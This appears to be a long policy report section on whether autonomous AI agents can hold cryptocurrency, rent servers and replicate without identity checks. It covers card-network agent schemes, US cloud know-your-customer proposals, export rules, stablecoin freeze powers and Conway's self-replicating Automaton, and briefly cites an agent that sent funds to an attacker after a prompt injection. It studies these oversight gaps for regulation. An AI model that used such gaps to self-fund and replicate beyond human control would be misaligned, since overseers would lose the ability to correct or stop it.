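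Daly describes two pilots from autumn 2026. In one, AI agents pay invoices that the buyer has already approved. The billing company Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agent, and another company, BILL, completes the payment. In the other, JPMorgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, tested an agent belonging to the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. The agent managed Hyundai Card's euros in a blockchain deposit account in Frankfurt and could ask to exchange currency. A Kinexys agent checked each request against a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed, then made the trade, referred it to a human or refused it. The second pilot did not involve a card payment. In both, the principal was a company that had set the terms in advance, and the agents did not choose suppliers or negotiate prices.

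US lawmakers have also asked which identity controls are needed when software starts a transaction. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that they pressed the stablecoin issuer Circle on this at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026, where stablecoins came up more than cards. Circle's Heath Tarbert told them that AI agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock.

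### Do the schemes tie agents more closely to people?

An agent that types a card number into a checkout page leaves little evidence of who runs it or what its user wanted. If the agent is enrolled with the card network, the network knows who operates it, and the agent leaves a signature and possibly a copy of its instructions.

The time limits in Verifiable Intent may matter even more for an AI with no responsible person. A program with a saved card number can keep using it until the card expires or somebody cancels it. Unlike ordinary bank rules, Mastercard's draft requires the user to sign new instructions at least every 30 days for an agent that buys on its own. If the user died or lost interest, the agent's authority would run out within a month, unless it could use her device to sign for itself.

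But the schemes are voluntary. Proposals to make agent credentials compulsory are discussed later. Someone who wanted to let an uncontrolled AI use a card could give it the card number without enrolling it in a scheme. If they did enrol the AI and signed everything it asked for, the police would have better evidence against them, but the payments would still go through. When a network vets a shopping assistant, which may buy things for thousands of people, it does not vet those people again.

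The schemes also make automated buying normal, which weakens one of the few defences that applied to every program, enrolled or not. Mastercard is testing a score in the US that estimates how likely it is that an AI agent started a transaction. The score is meant to give issuers confidence to approve legitimate agent purchases, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay*. Issuers would therefore be expected to find new evidence that software is probably spending a customer's money reassuring.

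Automation could become a much weaker sign of fraud as AI shopping grows. Suppose a shop receives 100 automated orders a month and 90 are fraudulent. The shop blocks them all, because it loses only ten sales by doing so. If AI shopping then becomes popular, the shop might receive 1,000 honest automated orders and still only 90 fraudulent ones. Only about 8% of automated orders would then be fraudulent, and blocking them all would mean losing 1,000 sales to stop 90 frauds, so the shop would probably stop blocking them. The Mondaq lawyers describe real merchants facing this choice, since blocking everything that looks automated would cost them sales.

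Signatures can restore the warning sign if enough honest agents use them. If 80% of the honest agents sign their requests and none of the fraudulent ones can, the unsigned orders consist of 200 honest and 90 fraudulent ones, so 31% are fraudulent. If 99% sign, 90% of the unsigned orders are fraudulent again, and the shop can refuse unsigned automated orders while turning away few honest ones. Whether the schemes strengthen or weaken the barrier therefore depends on how many honest agents enrol and on whether shops refuse the others. The networks' announcements contain no figures on either. Meanwhile, Forestell reports that Visa saw transactions started by malicious bots rise by 25% in six months, and by 40% in the US.

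Even near-universal enrolment would help only with orders that look automated. The Mondaq lawyers warn that the AI tools criminals use to test stolen cards can already imitate a human shopper. An unenrolled agent that imitated one would not be asked for a signature and would face only the fraud checks applied to human customers.

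## What must a customer prove to rent computing power?

A new customer with a working payment card already has most of what a cloud provider normally asks for. In 2021, the US Commerce Department sought public comment on how providers check identity. Commenters replied that providers had no uniform set of sign-up data but normally required an email address and a payment method. The replies appear in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls.

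No US law requires an ordinary cloud provider to verify who its customer is. An email address does not establish a customer's identity, and when a customer pays by card, the provider relies on the card issuer's check. Providers must not serve people on government sanctions lists, but checking a typed name against a list does not show that the name belongs to the person who typed it.

Providers ask for more mainly to protect themselves from fraud. If a customer runs up a bill on a stolen card, the provider bears the loss, and rented machines appeal to thieves because they can be used at once. Large clouds therefore tend to give a new account few or no GPUs until the customer requests more and has some payment history. Smaller GPU rental firms vary more. A firm that leases out a cluster of hundreds of chips will usually vet the customer company and negotiate a contract, while a self-service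 site may start a single machine as soon as the payment clears. Some clouds accept stablecoins from customers who have no account, which the next section covers.

Cloud providers, like banks, check customers more closely as the amount at risk grows, but a provider worried about unpaid bills has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

The US government first tried to change this because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2021). It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented servers,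 storage and networking, to verify the identity of foreign customers.

The department published its proposal three years later, in January 2024. By then President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had added two instructions, one on foreign companies that resell American cloud services and one on the training of large AI models.

The proposal covered any US person selling IaaS, including US resellers, but not the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. It applied to free trials, virtual servers and whole physical machines, but only if the service let customers run software they chose. A paid account with a company that hosts an AI model would therefore probably have fallen outside it.

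Each provider would have needed a customer identification programme (CIP), like those US banks use. It would have collected every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to reach the account. But it would have had to verify the identities of only foreign customers and the foreign beneficial owners of companies. As with banks, the provider would have needed only a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was.

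| | US bank rule | 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whose details the firm collects | Every customer's | Every customer's |
| Whose identity it verifies | Every customer's | Foreign customers' and foreign beneficial owners' |
| Identification number | Required | Not required |
| Beneficial owner | Anyone with 25% or more, plus one person in control | Anyone with 25% or more, or with substantial control |
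| How long it keeps identity records | Five years after the account closes | Two years after the account closes or someone last uses it |

The limit to foreign customers came from the 2021 order, which was about foreign threats, although commenters had generally supported verifying everyone. The limit meant that a provider would have had to decide whether a customer was foreign before it verified anything, using details the customer supplied along with internet and payment data. BIS asked for comments on whether those details would let providers tell foreign customers from others. If they would not, a foreign customer could have faced a weaker check by falsely claiming to be American.

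Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed their own CIPs. If a US provider received evidence that a reseller didn't have one, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts for a named foreign person, or for customers in a country with many malicious users.

As under the bank rule, an AI system could not have been the customer, because the 2021 order defines a "person" as an individual or an organisation. The proposal would not have required the provider to find out whether a program was operating the server.

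### Reports on large training runs

The 2024 proposal would also have required a US provider to tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer was using its service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included being aware that this was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid reporting by ignoring strong signs of such training. The report would have identified the customer and recorded the training run.

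The department planned to define such models by technical conditions that it could update. Until it did, the 2023 order set interim thresholds of more than 10²⁶ training operations and a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second at its peak, so the cluster would contain about 100,000 of them. A single H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The report would therefore have covered a few very large companies and not customers renting a few servers.

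The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to BIS (2024), and no final rule appears to have followed. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the instruction to propose identity checks remains in force.

### Checking only the largest customers

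Egan and Heim (2023) had meanwhile proposed a narrower scheme aimed at AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require firms that rent out large amounts of computing power to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, keep records and report high-risk customers. They argued that renting out computing power gives a government finer control than selling chips, because a buyer keeps the chip, whereas a provider can limit how much a customer rents and suspend access at any time.

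Egan and Heim wanted the government to set the threshold for identity checks with industry and revise it, keeping it high enough to exempt developers who were nowhere near the most capable models. The 2024 proposal had a size threshold for training reports but none for identity checks, so a foreigner renting one small server would have faced verification under that proposal but not under Egan and Heim's scheme.

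*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) gives providers four roles: protecting AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. It takes the 2023 order as its case study and so uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It argues that providers already hold most of the data needed to estimate how much computing a customer has used and whether the customer is training a model or running one, and that they can do this without reading the customer's data.

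A provider can use its own billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. For example, a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.6% of the 2023 order's threshold. But each provider sees only its own bills, so a customer who uses several providers could pass a threshold without any of them noticing, unless the providers or a government combined their records.

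Both works were mainly about the development of powerful models. Their thresholds save money and protect privacy by leaving out small customers, which would include an AI system renting only enough computing power to run one copy of itself.

### Objections on cost and privacy

Most commenters on the American plan in 2021 said new duties would burden providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the 2024 proposal could affect as few as 25 firms, or as many as 1,837 if every telecommunications reseller in the country also resold cloud services. It expected a manager to need about two weeks to write a customer identification program, and between half a week and two weeks for each later update.

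Those fixed costs would be trivial for a large cloud but noticeable for a reseller with ten employees. BIS proposed letting US resellers adopt their provider's programme. The cost of checking each new account is harder to avoid. If a check costs $5, that is under 1% of the first month's bill for a customer who rents a GPU at a dollar an hour, but it equals the whole bill for a customer who rents a $5 server for a small website. Checking only customers above a size threshold avoids most of this cost but misses small customers.

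Commenters also warned that the powers to ban accounts would drive foreign customers to providers based elsewhere. The same concern applies to identity checks, and it is one reason Egan and Heim wanted other governments to adopt similar schemes. Some commenters thought the rules would fail anyway because malicious users were skilled enough to avoid verification. Whether they are right depends on how often checks fail, which is discussed later.

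Commenters wanted any rule to respect European and Californian privacy law. The 2021 order had listed national identification numbers among the records providers should keep. BIS dropped them in 2024, saying that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. It also proposed limiting access to identity records to staff and third parties who needed them. Heim and colleagues reply that providers can measure usage without seeing confidential data, but that does not help a customer whose passport scan a small hosting company has to store securely for two years.

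### The export rule of November 2026

While the identification proposal stalled, the US government reached some cloud customers through export controls on chips. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries rose up the list of importers as data centres there served Chinese customers. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network.

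In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required Chinese buyers of certain chips to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A larger change, an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports.

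A seller needs a licence to export advanced AI chips or servers if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question. The count includes linked data centres that share resources and balance their workloads.

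Restricted customers are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. For example, a Dublin subsidiary with a parent in Shanghai is restricted. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while National Law Review counts 22.

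According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one.

A chip seller must obtain enough information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide this, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller first resolves the doubt. Sellers who do not need a licence must still tell the recipient in writing that a later forbidden use would require one (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).

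Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 2,000 H100s for European customers. The seller reviews the data centre's customer checks, finds no restricted companies and ships the chips without a licence. A year later, the data centre wants to rent 800 of them to the Dublin subsidiary. The data centre now needs a US licence itself, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer even though the chips stay on the same racks. BIS would review the application case by case.

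Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they must stop or face export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule does not define "significant volume". The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products a shop displays, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Katten notes that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this exemption by giving operators who serve such systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

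BIS also reads a 2023 rule as already requiring a licence when a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's capacity. Because that test depends on the customer's share, it could apply to a customer well below 12 million TPP. On this reading, some past deals were unlawful when made, a position that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

The rule may also face a challenge to its legal basis, because BIS acted without a new statute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to regulate such services.

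### How large is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, according to Nvidia, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). A restricted customer therefore passes the trigger of 12 million TPP with 758 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 95 servers are enough.

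| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the trigger | One eight-chip server as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.1% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1.4% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 3.6% |

The chip figures come from the National Law Review. BIS set the threshold in total processing performance (TPP), so the number of chips it allows falls as chips improve. It already allows less than a third as many B300s as H100s.

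At a dollar an hour per chip, 758 H100s cost about $546,000 a month. The 64 copies in the earlier example, with one H100 each, would reach about 8% of the trigger. If the population kept doubling every two months, it would be using more than 758 chips after about 19 months, but it would still not count unless its customer of record was a restricted company.

The trigger is nonetheless far below the 2023 order's thresholds. At peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The order's thresholds were based on the total operations in a training run, while TPP is based on the chips a customer can access and, as the law firms describe the definition, includes no measure of time. A data centre can therefore check a contract against the trigger on the day it signs, but it would have to keep counting operations to apply a limit on the total.

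The rule also does not clearly say whether a data centre must add up its separate restricted customers, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes. If it must, 95 unrelated Chinese companies renting one server each would together pass the trigger, and the data centre would have to learn where every small corporate customer has its headquarters to rule that out. If it does not have to, it can ignore anyone who rents only a few servers.

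### Europe and China

EU law has no general requirement that cloud providers verify who rents a server. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires them to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Its requirements for identity data apply to internet domain names. The Digital Services Act makes online marketplaces collect and check the details of traders who sell to consumers through them, but this does not cover customers who rent servers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and puts the resulting duties on the company that provides the model.

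China has gone much further. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing network access, domain registration, or services for publishing information, and to refuse users who won't provide them. Large Chinese cloud providers require real-name verification before a customer can buy a server in mainland China. China's 2023 rules on synthetic media extended identity checks to services that generate text, images and audio. A customer with no usable identity document would therefore face a check at the cloud provider itself, however small the purchase. But the checks only link an account to a name, and a person who verifies an account can hand it to someone else or to a program.

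### Access to hosted models

An AI agent that runs on somebody else's model needs an account with the model's host, not powerful chips, so none of these thresholds would restrict it directly. OpenAI and Anthropic verify only some customers, and they decide when to check based on the product or use, whereas export law's thresholds are based on computing power. A customer who sends a few requests to a sensitive model may therefore face an ID check while a much heavier user of an ordinary model doesn't.

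Since September 2025, Anthropic has also barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. This restriction resembles the ownership test in the November export rule, but Anthropic imposed it by contract.

The export rule may now give AI companies a legal reason to ask similar questions. If an AI company runs its models in a large data centre outside the US and provides them to restricted companies, the data centre may need a licence. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that cloud customers may have to change the terms they offer their own customers.

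Unlike a firm that rents out bare machines, a model host processes every request, so it can look for misuse in what an account does, regardless of who opened it. But many customers build products on hosted models for thousands of their own users, and the host may know only the customer, not those users. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on a rented server, which leaves any identity check to the cloud provider.

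### Whom the rules would identify

The November rule's text does not cover data centres inside the US, because a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have covered customers there. US law is therefore strictest about large customers abroad and has almost no identity requirement for customers at home.

| Customer | Identified under US rules now in force? | Under the 2024 proposal? |
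|---|---|---|
| An American who rents one GPU server from a US cloud | No | Details collected but not verified |
| A French citizen in Paris who rents the same server | No | Yes |
| A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in the US | No | Yes, with its foreign beneficial owners |
| A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in Norway | Its headquarters and ownership, through the data centre's checks | Only if the seller is a US provider or resells one |
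| A French citizen who rents one server from a Norwegian firm | No | Only if the firm resells a US cloud |

Even in the fourth row, the law requires less than a bank's identity check does. The November rule concerns where a company has its headquarters and who owns or controls it. A data centre could establish both from corporate records without examining the passport of the employee who signed the contract.

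For an AI system that rents a few servers, the size of the order matters more than the customer's country, because the rule in force starts at about 95 H100 servers. A proposal to start at one server has not become law. Under that proposal, an AI system using a foreign person's account would have left a verified name in the provider's records, while one using an American's account would have left whatever name the American or the AI had entered. Currently, the closest thing to an identity check on a small cloud customer in the US is the one made by the bank that issued the customer's card.

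## Can an AI hold money and buy servers with no identity check?

A program can hold digital money without an identity check, and in February 2026 a company began offering to rent servers to programs that pay with it. Paying this way avoids even the card issuer's check. Several companies can still interrupt the arrangement, and there seems to be no public record of an AI agent earning enough to cover its own running costs.

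### Money that belongs to whoever has the key

A program creates a self-custody wallet by generating a long random number, the secret key, and calculating a public address from it. Anyone can send tokens to the address. To transfer them, the holder signs an instruction with the secret key, and the computers that maintain the blockchain check the signature. The signature shows that the signer had the key, but not whether the signer was a person, a company or a program.

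Identification rules apply to firms that serve customers. A program can create a self-custody cryptocurrency wallet in a fraction of a second without contacting a bank or anyone else, so no firm has a duty to check the holder's identity.

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court would not accept that it owns the tokens in its wallet. But it can still control them if it has the key. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that control of the funds depends on the key, not on a verified identity. A court could award the tokens to a creditor, but the creditor could not move them without the key or the help of whoever issued them.

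Without a bank, there is also nobody who can reverse a mistake. Marino and Juels report that an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip somebody $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had slipped a command into its input. An AI on a rented server has a further problem, because it usually has to keep its key on a machine that somebody else controls.

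### Paying with x402

x402 is a protocol by which software pays for a web service in stablecoins as part of the request itself. It takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and which websites hardly ever used. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent:

1. The agent requests the forecast from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and a blockchain address to pay.
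3. The agent signs a one-cent payment from its wallet and repeats the request with proof of payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment and sends the forecast.

The seller learns which address paid, and may recognise it next time, but doesn't learn who controls it. Ordinarily, somebody would first have to open an account and choose a plan. Circle's *Meet Steve* (2026) says this is where most agents get stuck. Circle issues USDC, a dollar stablecoin, so it has an interest in solving the problem.

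In a test on the last three matches of the 2026 World Cup, Circle gave eight agents USDC wallets and told them to earn as much as they could by betting on the results through Polymarket, a prediction market. The agents paid per request for match data and other services, and none exceeded the spending limits set by Circle's staff. The test shows that software can buy services this way unsupervised, but not that it can support itself, because Circle provided the money. The agents ended with a little over $10,000, but Circle's write-up doesn't give their starting balances. Circle also states that it does not verify the identity of any agent that uses its tools.

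### Conway and the Automaton

An agent that can buy a forecast still needs a computer to run on. Conway Research claimed to have solved that problem with Automaton, an open-source program that runs an AI agent, and Conway Cloud, a linked service that rents servers to such agents.

The GitHub page for Conway Research's *Automaton* says an agent can buy Linux servers, domain names, and the use of models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The agent pays in stablecoins, with "no human account setup required". *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article from the cryptocurrency news outlet Bankless, says the service requires no account, no KYC and no registration by a human.

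When somebody first runs Automaton, the program creates its own wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway. The person chooses a name, writes the agent's first instructions and enters the creator's blockchain address. After that the agent decides what to do, acts, checks the result and repeats. It buys credits over x402, in amounts from $5 to $2,500. When credits run low, it switches to a cheaper model and runs less often, and it stops when they reach zero.

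A successful agent can rent another server, fund a new wallet and write instructions for a copy of itself. Conway Research gave every agent three fixed rules, which forbid harm and fraud and require it to support itself through honest work. The creator can inspect every change the agent makes to its own code.

Conway Research called Automaton the first AI that could earn its own existence and replicate without needing a human. That was an overstatement even by the company's own description, since a human writes the first instructions and normally provides the first money. But a creator known only by a blockchain address remains unidentified, and nothing requires the creator to keep monitoring the system.

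In its critique *Position*, the AI safety group COAI Research asks who would be responsible for harm such an agent caused, and doubts that the three rules would hold when an agent was about to run out of money. It also thinks that current versions probably can't do serious harm. According to Bankless, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that agents like these lengthen the time before humans notice and correct what an AI is doing.

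### Did any agent cover its costs?

Qu and colleagues set out the condition for an agent to pay its own way. Over some period, its expected revenue R must at least equal its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

The few published accounts of real agents fall far short of this. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, vmxd retells a user's report about software whose description matches Automaton's. The agent ran for 14 days, spent $39.26 on model use and earned nothing. It completed 276 goals, but these were tasks such as drafting sales proposals for nonexistent customers. Running it cost only about $2.80 a day. vmxd argues that a wallet solves the easy half of the problem, because an agent can pay by calling a function but can't earn without customers.

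*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis, is presented as an agent's own account of more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. According to the post, the agent had about $7.61 in credits left, and all 371 helper agents it had started were dead. The post ends by asking for tips but gives no figure for earnings, and nobody has verified the account.

An agent outside Conway did slightly better. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife reports that the agent's income covered about 2% of its costs and that all five of its ways of earning had failed within 40 days. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each and that one of them, nicknamed Sami, was still running after five months. The similarity between the names Sami and samiopenlife may be a coincidence, but if both reports describe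 the same agent, its $600 grant and $50 of earnings would have left $1,720 of its first 79 days' costs for somebody else to pay.

These are mostly anonymous posts, and nobody has audited the accounts. Qu and colleagues think self-supporting agents could arrive soon but accept that none exists yet. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which the best agents finished only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Agents have improved since then, and an agent needs only one profitable line of work to support itself. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and reportedly earned about $200 in a week, or about $1.19 an hour. That is slightly more than the dollar an hour that a GPU costs in the earlier example. However, the money came through a publishing platform, and platforms normally pay a person or company with an account.

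### Who could still refuse

An Automaton deals only with Conway, but Conway depends on other companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google developed most of the models Conway lists. Circle issues the USDC that Tiphis's agent used to pay. Conway's creator, who goes by Sigil, bought physical servers for it, and Conway presumably needs ordinary money for such bills. Four kinds of company could therefore interrupt an agent's operation, and each kind has different legal obligations.

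| Firm | What it can stop | Whom the law makes it identify |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Movement of its tokens, in any wallet | Its direct customers, under a US proposal |
| Exchange | Conversion into ordinary money | Its customers |
| Server operator | The machine the agent runs on | Usually nobody, for a small customer |
| Model provider | Use of its model | Usually nobody; some providers check by choice |

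### The stablecoin issuer

The issuer of a stablecoin controls the program that records who holds how much. The programs behind USDC and Tether's dollar token let the issuer block an address, after which the tokens there can't be moved, even with the right key. If an AI holds its own key, a bank can't freeze its USDC, but Circle, the issuer, still can.

Somebody must first find the address and have a reason to block it. An AI that earned its money honestly and spent it on servers might have broken no law, so a court might have no grounds for an order. Qu and colleagues suggest changing this by attaching legal duties to an agent's funds, which authorities could then freeze or seize, while people who enable or profit from the agent stay liable. Freezing would work for USDC but not for bitcoin, which has no issuer. It has limits even for stablecoins, which Marino and Juels note remain popular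 with money launderers.

US law is about to require payment stablecoin issuers to have the power to freeze transactions. The GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, lets only authorised firms issue payment stablecoins and treats those firms as financial institutions under anti-money-laundering law. On 8 April 2026, FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed rules to put this into practice (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Issuers would need to be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT, Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) adds that the duties would also cover later transactions in a token between other holders.

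The identity rules would have a much narrower reach. In June 2026 five federal agencies proposed that stablecoin issuers run a customer identification programme (CIP), as banks do (PYMNTS's *Federal Agencies Propose Identity Verification Rule for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026)). The agencies limited the proposal to an issuer's direct customers and provisionally rejected a "global" duty to check everyone who holds the token, which they considered unfeasible (Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026)).

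Suppose Circle sells a million USDC to an exchange, which sells 100 to a woman. She sends 20 to an AI agent, which spends them on a server from Conway. Circle must identify the exchange, and the exchange must identify the woman. Nobody has to identify the agent, although Circle must be able to freeze its 20 USDC.

Most of this is not yet binding. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), and from July 2028 exchanges and similar firms may not deal in stablecoins that break the rules. The OCC, a federal bank regulator, finished its rule for issuers in October 2026 but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule. The money-laundering, sanctions and identification rules were still proposals in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). The money-laundering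 and sanctions duties would start 12 months after the final rule appears (Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act*), so they could not apply before late 2027.

### The exchange

In both the US and the EU, an exchange that swaps tokens for ordinary money must identify its customers, much as a bank must. It must also follow the travel rule, which requires a firm sending a payment to pass the names of the sender and recipient to the next firm. US law applies the rule to transfers of $3,000 or more. FATF, which sets the international standard for banks, extended the rule to crypto firms in 2019. Since the end of 2024, the EU has applied it to crypto transfers of any size. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custody wallet, an EU firm must also assess whether the wallet belongs to the customer.

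The travel rule applies only if a firm handles at least one end of a payment. When a payment goes directly from one self-custody wallet to another, no firm has to collect names, so an agent's one-cent payment for a weather forecast falls outside the rule, as would a $5,000 payment for servers.

The EU goes further in Regulation 2024/1624, which also governs bank customers from July 2027. It forbids crypto firms to keep anonymous accounts, or accounts that let customers hide their transactions, including with coins designed for anonymity. The ban covers only accounts that a firm keeps for somebody, though people often call it a ban on anonymous crypto. It does not prohibit self-custody wallets or apply to companies that only supply wallet software and can't access the money.

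Marino and Juels see exchanges as a point of control. This works on human criminals because they eventually want ordinary money, for example to pay a mortgage. An AI that can pay for servers in USDC has less need of ordinary money and can leave the conversion to its suppliers. When Conway converts its customers' USDC into dollars, the exchange has to identify Conway, not the agents. An exchange that objected to the business could still close Conway's account, which would hurt every agent that relied on Conway. With only a few such sellers, this could be a strong control, but it would weaken as more of them appeared.

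Exchanges are better placed to reveal who started an agent. An Automaton's first few dollars normally come from its creator, who probably bought them on an exchange that checked a passport. The blockchain records the transfer publicly, so investigators could trace it back to the exchange and ask for the creator's name. That would help them hold a careless creator responsible, but it wouldn't help them stop an agent that was already covering its costs from its own earnings.

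### The server and the model

A server operator can shut down a machine no matter how much money is in the customer's wallet. Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent lasts only if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. In the earlier example, each copy needed sixty days to save enough for another, so the population shrinks if operators shut down the average copy in less than sixty days. If a new copy cost a tenth as much to set up, operators would have to shut down the average copy in less than six days.

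Either deadline looks easy to meet for an operator that is trying. But, as with ordinary cloud sign-up, US law doesn't require the operator to identify small customers, and an operator set up to serve AI agents has no reason to look for them. Qu and colleagues expect agents to spread over several providers and countries, so one strict operator would not be enough.

Model providers have more control over agents that depend on their models. *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and Yu, 2026) describes paid model access as tied to an account with one vendor and impossible to transfer. An Automaton has no account with Anthropic, so it can use Claude only through an intermediary, such as Conway, that has one. Anthropic could cut off every agent using that account by closing it, without identifying any of them. The same applies to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models and, according to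 Qu and colleagues, accepts cryptocurrency.

Conway's list also includes Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot can't withdraw the released weights, so an agent that ran its own copy of Kimi would depend only on whoever rented it a server.

### A register for agents that nobody owns

The know-your-agent schemes that card networks are building all assume a person or company is responsible for the agent. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a way to register agents without one.

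The agent submits a signed statement about itself to a public, append-only log. The log's operator replies with an HTTP 402 request for payment and adds the statement once the agent has paid. The field in the agent's credential that would normally name the person it acts for stays empty, which marks the agent as ownerless. After registration, the agent can earn a share of the fee whenever somebody pays to read its identity record.

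Morrison recognized that an agent could abuse this by paying itself. The draft recommends that operators ignore such payments and cap an agent's earnings relative to the fees it has paid. It also recommends that operators require evidence that a participant is a real human or has done substantial computation. An agent with no owner could provide only evidence of computation.

Such a register would give an agent a lasting name and a payment history, and a log operator could stop its earnings. But it would not give anyone a person to sue or require server operators to refuse unregistered agents.

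The proposal has little standing so far. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Morrison, who works at the company Alter Meridian, submitted it in July 2026 as an individual, not on behalf of a task force working group. Its intended status is "informational", so it would not be a standard even if published. It expires on 8 January 2027 unless Morrison renews it. Morrison is writing the accompanying software, which is switched off by default.

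### Is access to cryptocurrency a dangerous capability?

AI developers test models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that suggest a model could do great harm. Marino and Juels argue that "the mere ability to access" cryptocurrency and smart contracts should count as one. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out tokens automatically. Evaluators already treat acquiring resources as dangerous, and Marino and Juels regard acquiring cryptocurrency as virtually the same thing, since people readily exchange it for goods and services. They add that cryptocurrency makes the harm worse, because nobody can easily stop a payment, reverse it or find out who made it.

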